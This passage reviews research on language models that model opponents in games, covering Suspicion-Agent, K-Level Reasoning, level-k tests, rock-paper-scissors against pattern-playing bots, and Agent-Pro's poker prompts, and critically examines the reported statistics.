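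Language models made a third approach possible, in which a researcher prompts the model to reason about what the opponent thinks. The models have already learned from human writing how people reason about each other. The two best-known early attempts used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their scores are mainly of historical interest because current models are far stronger, but later systems reused many of their ideas.

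### Suspicion-Agent

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, had GPT-4 play Leduc Hold'em without any training on the game. Their program prompts the model to:

1. Turn the game state, which the simulator stores as numbers, into text.
2. Read the record of past games and describe how the opponent tends to play each card.
3. Estimate the probability of each card the opponent might hold, using that description and the current betting.
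4. Propose several plans, predict how the opponent would respond to each one with each possible card, estimate the chances of winning, and choose an action.

This is the first-order version. The second-order version adds a few questions to step 2 about when the agent's actions are likely to influence the opponent and how the agent's habits look to an opponent who can't see its cards.

Suspicion-Agent played 100 games against each of four programs. It won 142 chips from NFSP (a network trained by self-play), 45 from DQN and 24 from DMC, and lost 22 to CFR+, a variant of CFR. CFR+ won 44 chips in total against the first three programs, while Suspicion-Agent won 211. This difference is consistent with successful exploitation, although two thirds of Suspicion-Agent's 211 chips came from NFSP, which called every bet.

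A player could win or lose up to 14 chips in a single game. If results varied by about 4 chips a game, luck alone would give the 100-game totals a standard deviation of about 40 chips. Only the win over NFSP is clearly larger than that.

Guo and colleagues also compared versions of the agent with and without an opponent model. Against DMC, the version with no opponent model lost 72 chips, the first-order version lost 26, and the second-order version won 24. Against CFR+, the version with no opponent model lost 89 chips and the second-order version lost 22. The results improved with each added order, but the 50-chip gap between the first- and second-order versions against DMC could easily be luck.

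If CFR+ was close to equilibrium, the improvement against it also can't have come from exploitation, since nobody can profit from an equilibrium player on average. The agent must have either made fewer mistakes or been luckier.

It's also unclear why second-order reasoning would help against DMC, a fixed program that didn't model the agent's habits during the match. DMC did fold to some bets, but the agent needed only first-order reasoning to predict when a bluff would make it fold. The second-order version raised more often than the others, so the extra questions may have helped only by making GPT-4 more aggressive. A prompt of the same length that encouraged bluffing without mentioning the opponent's beliefs would have tested this.

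Suspicion-Agent had unusually good information, because its record included the opponent's private card after every game. In a 50-game test without those cards, its winnings from DMC fell from 36 chips to 18 and its losses to CFR+ rose from 16 to 45. Each game took several minutes and cost nearly a dollar. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the agent lost 55 chips on average. Chen and colleagues retested it in 2026 in a comparison of agents in Leduc.

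### K-Level Reasoning

Suspicion-Agent considers both sides within one line of reasoning. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, instead used separate model calls to simulate the opponents. In a five-player game of "guess 0.8 of the average", the basic version works as follows:

1. For each of the four opponents, start a new session with the model, supply the rules and that opponent's past choices, and ask for a choice.
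2. Give the four answers to the player as another expert's predictions, and ask for a number.

In one example, the predictions were 50, 57, 45 and 55. The model averaged them to get 51.75, multiplied that by 0.8 to get 41.4, and recommended 41 or 42.

Zhang and colleagues call this version K=2 because they count a choice made without any prediction as level 1. The usual numbering starts at 0, which makes this version level 1 and their K=3 version level 2. In K=3, each simulated opponent first receives predictions of what everyone else will do. With four opponents, their algorithm needs five model calls a round for K=2, and 21 for K=3 unless the program reuses some predictions.

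They tested K=2 in the guessing game and in an auction where five players bid for water over ten days. Only the highest bidder gets water each day, and players who go too long without it die. In each game, one GPT-4 player used one prompting method and its four GPT-4 opponents used another. Each pairing of methods was tested in ten games. The table gives averages over seven kinds of opponent, and the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per guessing game.

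| Method | Guessing rounds won | Days survived in the auction | Tokens written | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16% | 6.5 | 100 | 14,900 |
| Think step by step | 42% | 7.4 | 1,800 | 25,100 |
| Predict the opponents, then answer, in one call | 40% | 6.2 | 1,300 | 32,100 |
| Answer, get feedback, then revise | 37% | 7.7 | 6,900 | 152,400 |
| K-Level Reasoning (K=2) | 65% | 9.0 | 1,600 | 124,900 |

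K-Level Reasoning did best in both games, and the token counts suggest that longer reasoning wasn't the cause. It generated slightly less text than step-by-step thinking. It used five times as many tokens in total, but nearly all of them were game records that were reread in each new session. The feedback method generated four times as much text as K-Level Reasoning and won far less often.

Asking the model to predict its opponents' moves and answer in a single call wasn't enough either. This did no better than step-by-step thinking in the guessing game and slightly worse than a direct answer in the auction, so the benefit seems to have come from the separate simulations.

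The K=2 players' advantage depended on having past choices to work from. In the first round, when there were none, they guessed 38.4 on average, a depth of 1.18 levels, while players told to think step by step reached 1.25. Zhang and colleagues found that K-Level Reasoning's predictions were more accurate than single-call predictions from the start, and became very accurate in the second half of the game.

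They also tested the methods against four programmed opponents that followed simple rules:

| What the opponents choose | Step by step | Prediction in one call | K-Level Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 87% | 80% | 97% |
| Random numbers around 40 | 67% | 76% | 77% |
| A falling sequence, the same for all four | 6% | 15% | 48% |
| Falling sequences with different steps | 44% | 46% | 74% |
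| The last round's target | 12% | 6% | 75% |
| Random numbers around the last round's target | 15% | 14% | 18% |

K-Level Reasoning was much better at countering opponents whose choices fell predictably. A player can beat four opponents who repeat the last target by guessing somewhat lower than they do. A player who also repeats the target scores nothing, because nobody wins a round when all five numbers are the same.

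K-Level Reasoning lost nearly all of its advantage when opponents' choices varied randomly around the last target. Some decline was inevitable, since each noisy opponent could land near the new target by luck. None of the opponents' six rules involves beliefs about the player, so the results show that the method can predict a pattern and respond to it, which requires only first-order reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues explain the model's predictions as implicit Bayesian inference, in which they converge on the opponent's true strategy as the record grows. This argument assumes, as the Bayesian poker programs do, that the opponent's strategy stays the same. The benefit also depended on the underlying model. Across the programmed opponents, K-Level Reasoning raised GPT-4's average win rate from 26% to 65%, but raised the small open model LLaMA-7B's only from 13% to 18%.

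### When a second level helps

Comparing K=3 with K=2 tests the value of a second level. Against players who answered directly, K=3 won 77% of guessing rounds, compared with 82% for K=2. Against K=2 players, it won 60%, compared with 52%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is best to think one level further than the opponent, and that a second extra level can backfire. This agrees with the theory, but each figure comes from only 100 rounds, so differences of 5 and 8 points could be luck. The auction supports the conclusion better, because K=3 lasted 8.3 days against K=2 opponents, compared with 6.8 for K=2, and neither had an advantage against players who answered directly.

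In their negotiation experiment, two players divided a pool of items. K-Level Reasoning won 59% of games, compared with 54% for step-by-step thinking, but the experiment can't measure how many levels deep a player reasons. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that in a simplified version of the game, the best response to any demand is to claim whatever is left. If a level-0 player demands three of five peppers, a level-1 player claims the other two and a level-2 player claims three again, so a level-2 demand is the same as a level-0 demand.

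Prompting a model to think about its opponent can also improve its play without helping it understand the opponent better. In the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal scores higher whatever the other player does, so the best choice doesn't depend on predicting the opponent's move. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that two GPT-4 players who made no predictions cooperated in all ten games, while two K=3 players betrayed each other in all ten.

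Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found a similar effect in a repeated game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the model played 150 rounds as the employee. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated the employee's reactions. A prompt to predict the employer before choosing raised the average payoff for all three models that tried it:

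| Model | Payoff with ordinary prompt | Payoff with prediction prompt | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Gemini's payoff rose by more than half even though its predictions were worse than coin flips, so accurate prediction can't explain its improvement. The prompt may have helped by making the models change their choices more often. Groups that switched more earned more, although that correlation is based on only eight groups. GPT-5, which reasons before answering without special instructions, earned 26.6 with the ordinary prompt, about the same as human players.

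A model that predicts well may just be continuing a trend. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 50 GPT-5 agents decided whether to join a project that became more valuable as more agents joined. Each round had a new price, and the equilibrium decision depended only on that price. When prices rose steadily and the agents' decisions were strongly interdependent, showing the agents three past rounds cut their average deviation from equilibrium from 11.1 participants to 5.6. When prices jumped up and down, the deviation fell only from 18.7 to 14.2, close to the 14.0 in isolated rounds with no history.

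Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extrapolating instead of reasoning about each other. But in a different jumping sequence, the same amount of history cut the deviation to 8.8, so history sometimes helped even without a trend. K-Level Reasoning's results against programmed opponents fit the extrapolation explanation fairly well, since its largest gains came against regular sequences.

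Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help with theory of mind either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on written questions about what characters believe. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.728 on one set of questions when limited to 1,000 tokens of thinking and 0.714 with no limit. On complex questions, longer reasoning was associated with lower scores. To separate the effect of how much a model thinks from what it thinks about, researchers need to compare a general instruction to think with an instruction to think about the other player. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) makes this comparison in a word-choice game. One prompt uses the instruction "Think step-by-step", while in another the model is asked what the other player will do given what each knows about the other.

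Zhang and Sarkar designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move, so a player's move shows its level. In one, two players each request a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66 and so on.

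The four models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, faced opponents up to level 9. When a description conveyed the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, usually because it stopped one level short. Its individual steps were correct, so it had miscounted how many were needed.

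Inferring the opponent's level of reasoning from 30 past moves was much harder in most games. Accuracy was 80–91% in the number-request game, but fell to 10–18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game, even when the opponent's moves had little noise. Current models can follow a long chain of "she thinks that I think", but often can't tell from the opponent's moves how long the chain should be. Against non-strategic opponents, the models tended to reason several levels too far.

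Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models mentioned in their written reasoning that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. In trials where they did, accuracy was between 21% and 40%, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 19% in the other trials. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that second-order reasoning itself helps. But the models weren't assigned at random to reason this way, and they may have done so more often in games or against opponents that were easier to predict.

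Reasoning at a second level is only useful if the opponent reasons at the first, and many don't. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 in beauty-contest games where people guessed about 37. If the target is two-thirds of the average guess, the best guess against such people is around 25, so the models reasoned too many levels deep. In his own tests, Teo found that the older Qwen 2.5 models stayed at one level throughout a repeated game instead of adjusting as they saw others play. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 did adapt its depth of reasoning to rock-paper-scissors opponents of different levels, and that it performed better than people.

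Models can also be trained for second-order reasoning. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write down what it thinks the opponent intended, what move the opponent expects from it, and what the opponent will do next. During training, a judge compares these statements with the opponent's actual reasoning and next move, and the model is rewarded for accuracy as well as for winning. The whole training method improved performance by an average of 22.1% across several games, but that figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from predicting the opponent's beliefs.

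## Unaided frontier models against pattern-playing bots in rock-paper-scissors

Suspicion-Agent and K-Level Reasoning guide a model through separate steps of thinking about its opponent. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so they may be able to work out an opponent's strategy without this help. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, where models played repeated rock-paper-scissors given only the rules and a record of the game so far.

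Rock-paper-scissors is a cleaner test of opponent modelling than poker, because a player can do consistently better than random play only by anticipating the opponent's moves.

### The game and the bots

Each game lasted 300 rounds. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averaged (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or about 0.67 points a round. The opponents were 15 simple programs, or bots, that the psychologists Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul had created to test people in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024).

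Seven of the bots are fixed. Each follows one rule for the whole game, making the move its rule prescribes 90% of the time and each of the other two moves 5% of the time. A player who knows the rule can therefore win 90% of rounds, tie 5% and lose 5%, which earns:

0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.65 points a round

That is about four times what random play earns. The other eight bots are adaptive. They count patterns in the player's past moves, predict the next move and always play the one that beats it.

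Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the smaller open model GPT OSS 120B in November and December 2025. Each model played 20 games against each bot, for a total of 6,000 rounds per pairing, so luck would shift a win rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. For every round, the model received a new prompt that contained the rules, all earlier moves and results, and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy and reply with a move.

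For comparison, Wang and colleagues used Brockbank and Vul's records of 411 people playing the same bots.

### Results against the fixed bots

Most of the rules are easiest to describe as moving "up" or "down". Moving up from rock means playing paper, which beats it, and moving down from rock means playing scissors, which loses to it. The seven fixed bots are:

- Two *cycling bots*, one of which always moves up from its own last move and the other down.
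- A *copying bot*, which repeats the player's last move.
- A *countering bot*, which plays the move that beats the player's last move.
- Two *outcome bots*, which move up, move down or repeat their last move, depending on whether they won, lost or tied.
- A *history bot*, whose next change depends on both the last result and the change it made before that.

*Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) reports the human win rates in the table and describes the experiments in detail. The share of the available gain rescales win rates so that random play (33.3%) is 0 and perfect prediction (90%) is 1.

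| Bots | People's win rate | People's share of the gain | Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling, copying and countering | 59–67% | 0.46–0.59 | Higher than people | Above chance |
| Outcome | 41% and 40% | 0.14 and 0.11 | Much higher than people | Near chance |
| History | 34% | 0.01 | Near chance | Near chance |

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 also found the patterns sooner than people. Wang and colleagues report that people eventually reached similar win rates, but this can't apply equally to all the bots, because Brockbank found that people began to exploit the outcome bots only in the last 100 rounds and never did as well against them as against the simpler bots.

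A fixed habit can't explain the stronger models' results, because doing well against both the copying bot and the countering bot requires a different response to each. A player that always plays whatever beats its own last move would win 90% of rounds against the copying bot but tie 90% against the countering bot.

The comparison with people is uneven because the models had a written list of every earlier move, while people saw only the latest result and the running scores. The people were also students playing for course credit, and those facing the fixed bots took an average of 2.3 seconds a round. The results show that the stronger models could find patterns in a full transcript better than these students could from memory, but not that the models would beat a motivated person with the same transcript.

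GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the game went on, even though it had more evidence about the opponent. Wang and colleagues suggest that it couldn't make good use of a long record. Giving it only the last few dozen rounds would have tested this explanation, since every fixed bot's rule depends on at most the last two rounds.

### Why some patterns are harder to find

One of the outcome bots repeats its move after a win, moves up after a loss and moves down after a tie. If a player notices it moving up and starts playing the counter, the counter works 90% of the time as long as the player keeps winning, because each loss makes the bot move up again.

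Eventually one of the bot's random moves beats the player. After this win, the bot repeats its move, and the same counter loses 90% of the time until another random move ends the losing run. Ties also come in runs. Winning, losing and tied runs all last ten rounds on average, so the player wins only a third of rounds, no better than chance. To do better, the player has to notice that the bot's behaviour depends on the last result. People noticed only part of this, as they reliably beat the outcome bots after a tie but not after a win or a loss.

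The history bot's rule covers nine situations, one for each combination of the last result and the bot's previous change. Each comes up about 33 times on average in a 300-round game. A player who knew what to track could learn the right reply to each situation after seeing it a few times, so everyone must have failed because it is hard to work out which past events matter, not because they had too little data.

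Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, tested a language-model agent that generates and tests hypotheses about its opponent. It succeeded and failed against mostly the same fixed bots as people did. When the researchers described each bot's strategy to it in words, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots. The agent could usually use a correct description of its opponent but often couldn't come up with one itself.

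### Earlier models in shorter games

The stronger models did much better than the models in earlier work. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. A win scored 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0, so random play earned 1 point a round on average.

Against an opponent that always made the same move, GPT-3 did little better than chance and GPT-3.5 did clearly better than chance, although Wang and colleagues describe both models as no better than random. GPT-4 always found the winning move after about three rounds. It also improved steadily against opponents that cycled through two or three moves, which GPT-3.5 could not exploit.

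Against opponents that copied or countered the player's last move, GPT-4 had at most a slight advantage over the older models, and none of the three did well. None did much better than chance against an opponent that played a favourite move 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. The best reply to that opponent would have earned an average of 1.55 points a round, although the models had only ten rounds to notice the preference.

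The copying and countering opponents allow the most direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues used nearly the same ones. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 exploited them easily. They had 30 times as many rounds as the models in Fan and colleagues' study, which explains some of the difference in results but probably not all of it. Fan and colleagues' opponents never deviated from their rules, so a few rounds should have been enough to recognize the patterns.

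Fan and colleagues also tested predicting an opponent separately from acting on the prediction. In a second game, each player chose between two options. One option always gave the opponent a higher payoff, so the opponent's choice was easy to predict, and the model's best move depended on that choice. The table gives the range of accuracy across four versions of the payoffs. Guessing would score 50%.

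| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best move, when asked only for a move | 10–50% | 0–10% |
| Correct prediction of the opponent, when asked for one first | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Best move after making that prediction | 25–65% | 60–75% |
| Best move when told what the opponent would do | 80–95% | 100% |

GPT-4 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but often failed to act on its prediction. It made no mistakes when the experimenters gave it the same information. Fan and colleagues found that the models sometimes ignored their predictions or changed them before choosing a move. An agent's correct statement about its opponent is therefore weak evidence that the agent used it to choose a move.

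### Programs that predict a player's moves

A win rate doesn't show how a player reaches its decisions. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits computer programs to improve their scores. They ran it separately on the games of people and of each model:

1. Start with a program that gives rock, paper and scissors equal probability.
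2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash the current program, along with some earlier programs and their scores, and ask it for an improvement.
3. Fit the new program's adjustable numbers, of which there can be at most ten, to some of the recorded games.
4. Score the program on how well it predicts the player's moves in other games, and on how simple its code is.
5. Repeat from step 2, building on the programs found so far.

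Wang and colleagues then chose the simplest program whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. The score is roughly the probability the program assigned to the player's actual move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, compared with 0.333 for guessing, so it captured a pattern but left much of the model's play unpredicted.

Most of the chosen programs have two main parts. One is a *value table*, which records how well each move has paid after each combination of both players' last moves. The other is an *opponent table*, which predicts the opponent's next move from its past moves. The opponent tables differ in size:

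| Player | What the opponent table records | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of previous moves | 27 |

Suppose a bot usually cycles from rock to paper to scissors. It plays each move a third of the time overall, so a three-entry table of long-run frequencies can't predict its next move. A nine-entry table that also tracks the bot's previous move shows that paper follows rock 90% of the time, so the player should choose scissors after rock. A 27-entry table that tracks the previous two moves could also predict a bot whose choice after rock depends on what it played before rock.

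Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models won more because they kept more complex models of the opponent. This is plausible, but the bots' rules suggest that the opponent tables can't be the whole explanation. People won around 60% of rounds against the cycling bots, and a player tracking only long-run frequencies could not have done that. Other parts of the human program, such as its value table and the extra weight it gives to recent moves, must account for some of those wins.

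The stronger models' biggest advantage over people was against the outcome bots, and the opponent tables don't easily explain this either. An outcome bot's next move depends on the last result, and therefore on both players' last moves. Gemini's and GPT 5.1's opponent tables leave out the player's own moves, but their value tables include them. Such a value table contains enough information to beat all the fixed bots except the history bot, the one bot that no player exploited.

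The program fitted to people's play has a similar value table, but it learns only from the move the player made. The programs for Gemini and GPT 5.1 also learn from what the other two moves would have earned. Learning from three outcomes per round instead of one could explain why the models found patterns sooner than people did. Removing each part of the programs in turn and refitting them would show how much each part contributes.

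### Why a good prediction doesn't reveal the mechanism

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, not as descriptions of what happens inside the players. When they refitted the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 to one another's games, the predictive scores differed by at most 0.017. Programs with 9-entry and 27-entry opponent tables therefore predicted much the same behaviour, and the data are only weak evidence for one over the other.

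The programs also carry their tables from round to round and update them after each move, whereas the language model in this experiment received each round as a new request and retained nothing except the transcript in its prompt. It may have computed something like a table from the transcript each time, or written down a guess such as "the opponent copies me" and checked it against recent rounds. Both methods could lead to similar moves.

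Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs after being prompted to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and produce models of human behaviour. Wang and colleagues checked the best programs at various levels of complexity for predicting the play of people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all used value learning, and most of those that predicted well included an opponent model. The chosen programs therefore weren't unusual, but the same ideas may recur because Gemini 2.5 Flash learned them from the literature.

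The human program is also limited because it describes the average of many people. If some had worked out a bot's rule and others were guessing, one program fitted to all of them might not describe any individual player.

New opponents would provide a stronger test. If GPT 5.1 tracks pairs of previous moves and Gemini tracks single moves, GPT 5.1 should beat a bot whose next move depends on its last two moves, while Gemini should struggle. Wang and colleagues also suggest looking for the proposed tables in the models' internal activity.

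### Results against adaptive bots

The simplest adaptive bot counts how often the player moves up, moves down or repeats a move. Suppose its counts are 40 ups, 30 downs and 30 repeats, and the player has just played rock. The bot predicts a move up, to paper, and plays scissors, so the player can win by repeating rock.

That win adds one to the count of repeats. The player can keep winning with rock until the count of repeats equals the count of ups, when the bot picks between the two predictions at random. Once repeats lead, the bot predicts rock and plays paper, so the player should switch to scissors. But each of these wins raises a lower count, so the highest count keeps losing its lead. At best, a player who tracks the same counts as the bot can repeat a pattern of two certain wins followed by a round in which the top two counts are tied. The player is equally likely to win or lose that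 round, for an average of 1 point, so the pattern earns (3 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.33 points a round.

Doing this deliberately requires second-order reasoning, because the player must work out what the bot predicts. Predicting the bot from its past moves is less reliable, since its behaviour changes whenever a different count becomes the highest.

People did better against bots that tracked less. Brockbank found that 17 of 21 people beat one of the two bots that keep only three counts, and 22 of 26 beat the other. Against the three bots with nine counts, people came out ahead of one and roughly level with the other two. All three bots with 27 counts beat people on average.

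The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 outperformed people against every adaptive bot, but they won less often against these bots than against most fixed bots. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of rounds, which is worse than random play would do on average. The three stronger models won only slightly more than a third.

Wang and colleagues attribute these weak results to the chosen programs, none of which accounts for what the opponent expects. All the players behaved like level-1 reasoners, who assume the opponent isn't modelling them. The adaptive bots also reason at level 1, so anticipating them requires level-2 reasoning.

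People who beat the simplest adaptive bots needn't have reasoned about the bots' predictions. Brockbank simulated 1,000 players who always made the same kind of change, such as moving up from their own last move, against a bot that tracked how the player responded to the bot's last move. About 36% of the simulated players gained a steady lead, averaging 0.2 more wins than losses a round. Most of the others broke even, and about 10% lost every round. A person could therefore beat this bot by trying different habits and keeping whichever one was winning.

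People's actual moves are consistent with this. Their changes from one move to the next were more regular against the bot that tracked how they responded to its moves than against the bot that tracked those changes. People can adapt successfully by favouring habits that a bot doesn't track, but they can learn to do so by trial and error.

GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning in Sohail and colleagues' experiment, so it is also too early to conclude that current models can't reason at a second level in this game. The two experiments used different opponents and prompts, and Wang and colleagues infer the level from programs that predict only part of each model's behaviour. Telling the models that the opponent might be tracking their moves would show whether they lack the ability or just don't use it unprompted.

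### Adaptation in poker tournaments

Poker tournaments between models offer far more data, but their rankings don't isolate opponent modelling. In the largest, reported in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. The models played in blocks of 100 hands. They saw both players' cards after every hand and had a full record of the block so far. They were instructed to play an equilibrium style by default and deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies.

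These are good conditions for opponent modelling, and some results look like exploitation. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini and made the third-highest profit overall, though it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. But Grok 4 was by far the most aggressive re-raiser, and a player who is equally aggressive towards everyone could win heavily from weak opponents without adapting to any of them. It would be evidence of adaptation if a model won more from the same opponent later in the 100 hands, and if that increase disappeared when the model played without the record of earlier hands.

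## Agent-Pro: written beliefs revised after lost hands

Agent-Pro, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, plays poker, explains its defeats in writing and adds the resulting advice to its own prompt, including a description of each opponent's style. A model that gets only the record of past play has to work out its opponents' habits again at every move, while Agent-Pro can reuse what it has written. The backbone model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in text that a person can read. Its best scores came from GPT-4, which current models have long overtaken, so the design is now more interesting than the scores.

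### Two beliefs before every action

At each decision, the prompt contains the rules, the agent's cards, the public cards, the betting so far and any advice from earlier hands. The model then writes:

1. A *self-belief*, which covers its own cards, its plan and the risks.
2. A *world-belief*, which covers the opponents and what their bets suggest.
3. An action.

The agent carries its beliefs forward to the next decision and revises them as new cards and bets appear.

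In one hand from the appendix to *Agent-Pro*, the agent held a king and a ten. Player 0 had raised before the first public cards were dealt, and the other two players had folded. The public cards were a seven, a five and a four, which didn't improve the agent's hand. Player 0 checked. The agent wrote that Player 0 was aggressive and had been "choosing to raise at every opportunity". It decided that an unexpected move might unsettle him, and raised. Player 0 folded.

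The raise worked, but the belief behind it was wrong. Player 0 had raised once and then checked twice. Those checks suggested weakness, which was a better reason to bluff than the one the agent gave. The agent also formed its belief from the betting in that hand, so the example doesn't show a stored note about an opponent's style changing what it did. Zhang and colleagues describe that effect only in general terms, reporting that the agent used its notes to bluff cautious players into folding and sometimes disguised its hand to tempt aggressive players into raising.

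Other hands in the appendix also show that a good result is weak evidence of good reasoning. The agent once called several raises with a five and a three, partly because its prompt gave every player infinite chips. The public cards then gave it four threes. In another hand, it won 50 chips despite describing the king and two of hearts as "off-suit", which means of different suits.

### Turning a lost hand into advice

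To collect training material, Zhang and colleagues dealt 500 random hands and kept 167 in which the agent lost a lot of chips. The agent plays one of these hands again with its latest prompt. If it loses, the model reviews the full record, including its own beliefs and any cards the opponents showed. The review prompt asks about:

- Correctness: did the beliefs about the agent, the game and the opponents match the result?
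- Consistency: did any beliefs or actions contradict themselves?
- Rationality: did the beliefs capture the opponents' real intentions?
- Reasons: which beliefs and actions caused the loss, and why?

Another prompt turns this review into two texts. The *Behavioral Guideline* contains a goal, a strategy and sometimes the hand as an example. The *World Modeling* text contains rules that are easy to overlook and a description of each opponent's style, based on their actions and the cards they showed.

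One guideline the agent learned is to play a weak hand cautiously, wait for the first public cards, and fold if they don't help. This advice doesn't depend on who the opponents are. The agent adds such general advice to the same prompt as its descriptions of opponents, so it's hard to tell which of the two improved its play.

### Replaying the hand and searching for a better prompt

The agent replays the same deal against the same opponents and keeps the new text only if its score improves. Otherwise, the model writes another version. After three failed retries, the agent discards the hand.

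Bad advice can pass this check because the agent trains on hands it has already lost. Suppose a call wins 10 chips 60% of the time and loses 10 the rest of the time. Calling earns 2 chips on average, but the collection of lost hands includes only the times it lost. An instruction to fold would improve the score on each of those deals but make the agent worse overall.

Agent-Pro therefore also tests each new prompt on other deals. The four players take turns with each set of cards and in each seat, which makes 16 games per deal. The prompt's score is:

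Δ = average over all games of (agent's chips − chips of the opponent who did best in that game)

The search for a better prompt then works as follows:

1. Write eight candidate revisions of the current prompt.
2. Test the candidates in order, and accept the first whose score beats the current prompt's.
3. Continue from the accepted prompt with another lost hand.
4. If all eight candidates fail, go back a step and try an alternative to the current prompt.
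5. At the end, choose the prompt with the highest score found anywhere in the search.

This is a *depth-first search*, because it follows one line of revisions as far as it can before returning to the alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues scored each candidate prompt on only two deals, or 32 games. If the standard deviation were about 10 chips a game, the average of 32 independent games would have a standard error of about 1.8 chips. Swapping the cards and seats removes some of the luck, but a search that keeps choosing the highest score will still favour lucky prompts. The agent may therefore have chosen a worse prompt than it could have, though this doesn't bias the final results, which come from new deals.

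Agent-Pro can't do any of this training against a real opponent. A deal in a real game happens once, and a person who played it again would remember it. Testing all eight candidates also takes 256 games, during which the opponents must not learn anything. Agent-Pro therefore needs copies of its opponents that it can run on demand. Such copies would also make it possible to measure the opponents' strategies directly, by recording how often they bet, call and fold with each kind of hand.

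### Results in four-player hold'em

Agent-Pro played limit Texas Hold'em against DQN, DMC and GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues dealt 100 new hands and played each in all 16 arrangements, for 1,600 games, then averaged the results of five repetitions. They compared Agent-Pro with several other prompting methods, including ReAct, which tells the model to write down a thought before it acts. The table shows the average chips won per game with each backbone model.

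| Agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | −1.1 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| ReAct | −0.3 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Agent-Pro with beliefs only | −0.1 | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| Agent-Pro after learning | 1.2 | 4.3 | −1.4 |

A human player averaged 5.7 chips against the same opponents. DMC, the strongest of the three, won 1.1 chips a game at the table with the GPT-4 agent. DMC still finished ahead of Agent-Pro when Agent-Pro used either of the other two backbones.

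Writing beliefs helped all three models, but much of the gain may have come from thinking before acting. With GPT-4, ReAct, which gives the model a general instruction to think, added 0.8 chips over the plain model, while writing beliefs added 1.3. Across the three models, writing beliefs added only 0.2 to 0.5 chips more than ReAct.

Learning made a larger difference for the two GPT models, adding 1.3 chips for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for GPT-4. Luck is unlikely to explain these gains, because even with a standard deviation of 10 chips a game, the standard error over 1,600 independent games would be only 0.25 chips. Swapping the cards also made the comparison fairer. Agent-Pro's test used such duplicate deals before Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, who believed in 2026 that they were the first to do so in a poker benchmark for language models.

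Llama2-70B gained only 0.4 chips from learning. Its results worsened during the first half of training, then recovered as it settled on folding at the start of the hand to lose as little as possible. GPT-3.5 also became cautious and often folded in the later stages. Training on lost hands could have encouraged this, since folding nearly always improves the score on a hand that previously lost many chips. GPT-4 developed a more flexible style and sometimes bluffed with bad hands.

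Most of the GPT-4 agent's improvement came from chips lost by DQN, the weakest opponent. The full agent won 2.9 chips a game more than the plain model did, while DQN lost 1.7 more, GPT-3.5 lost 0.6 more and DMC won 0.6 less. At Agent-Pro's table, DQN lost 72% of the chips that the agent and DMC won. DQN lost about as much at the human player's table (4.0 chips a game) as at Agent-Pro's (3.9), but GPT-3.5 lost 2.4 at the human's table and only 1.5 at Agent-Pro's.

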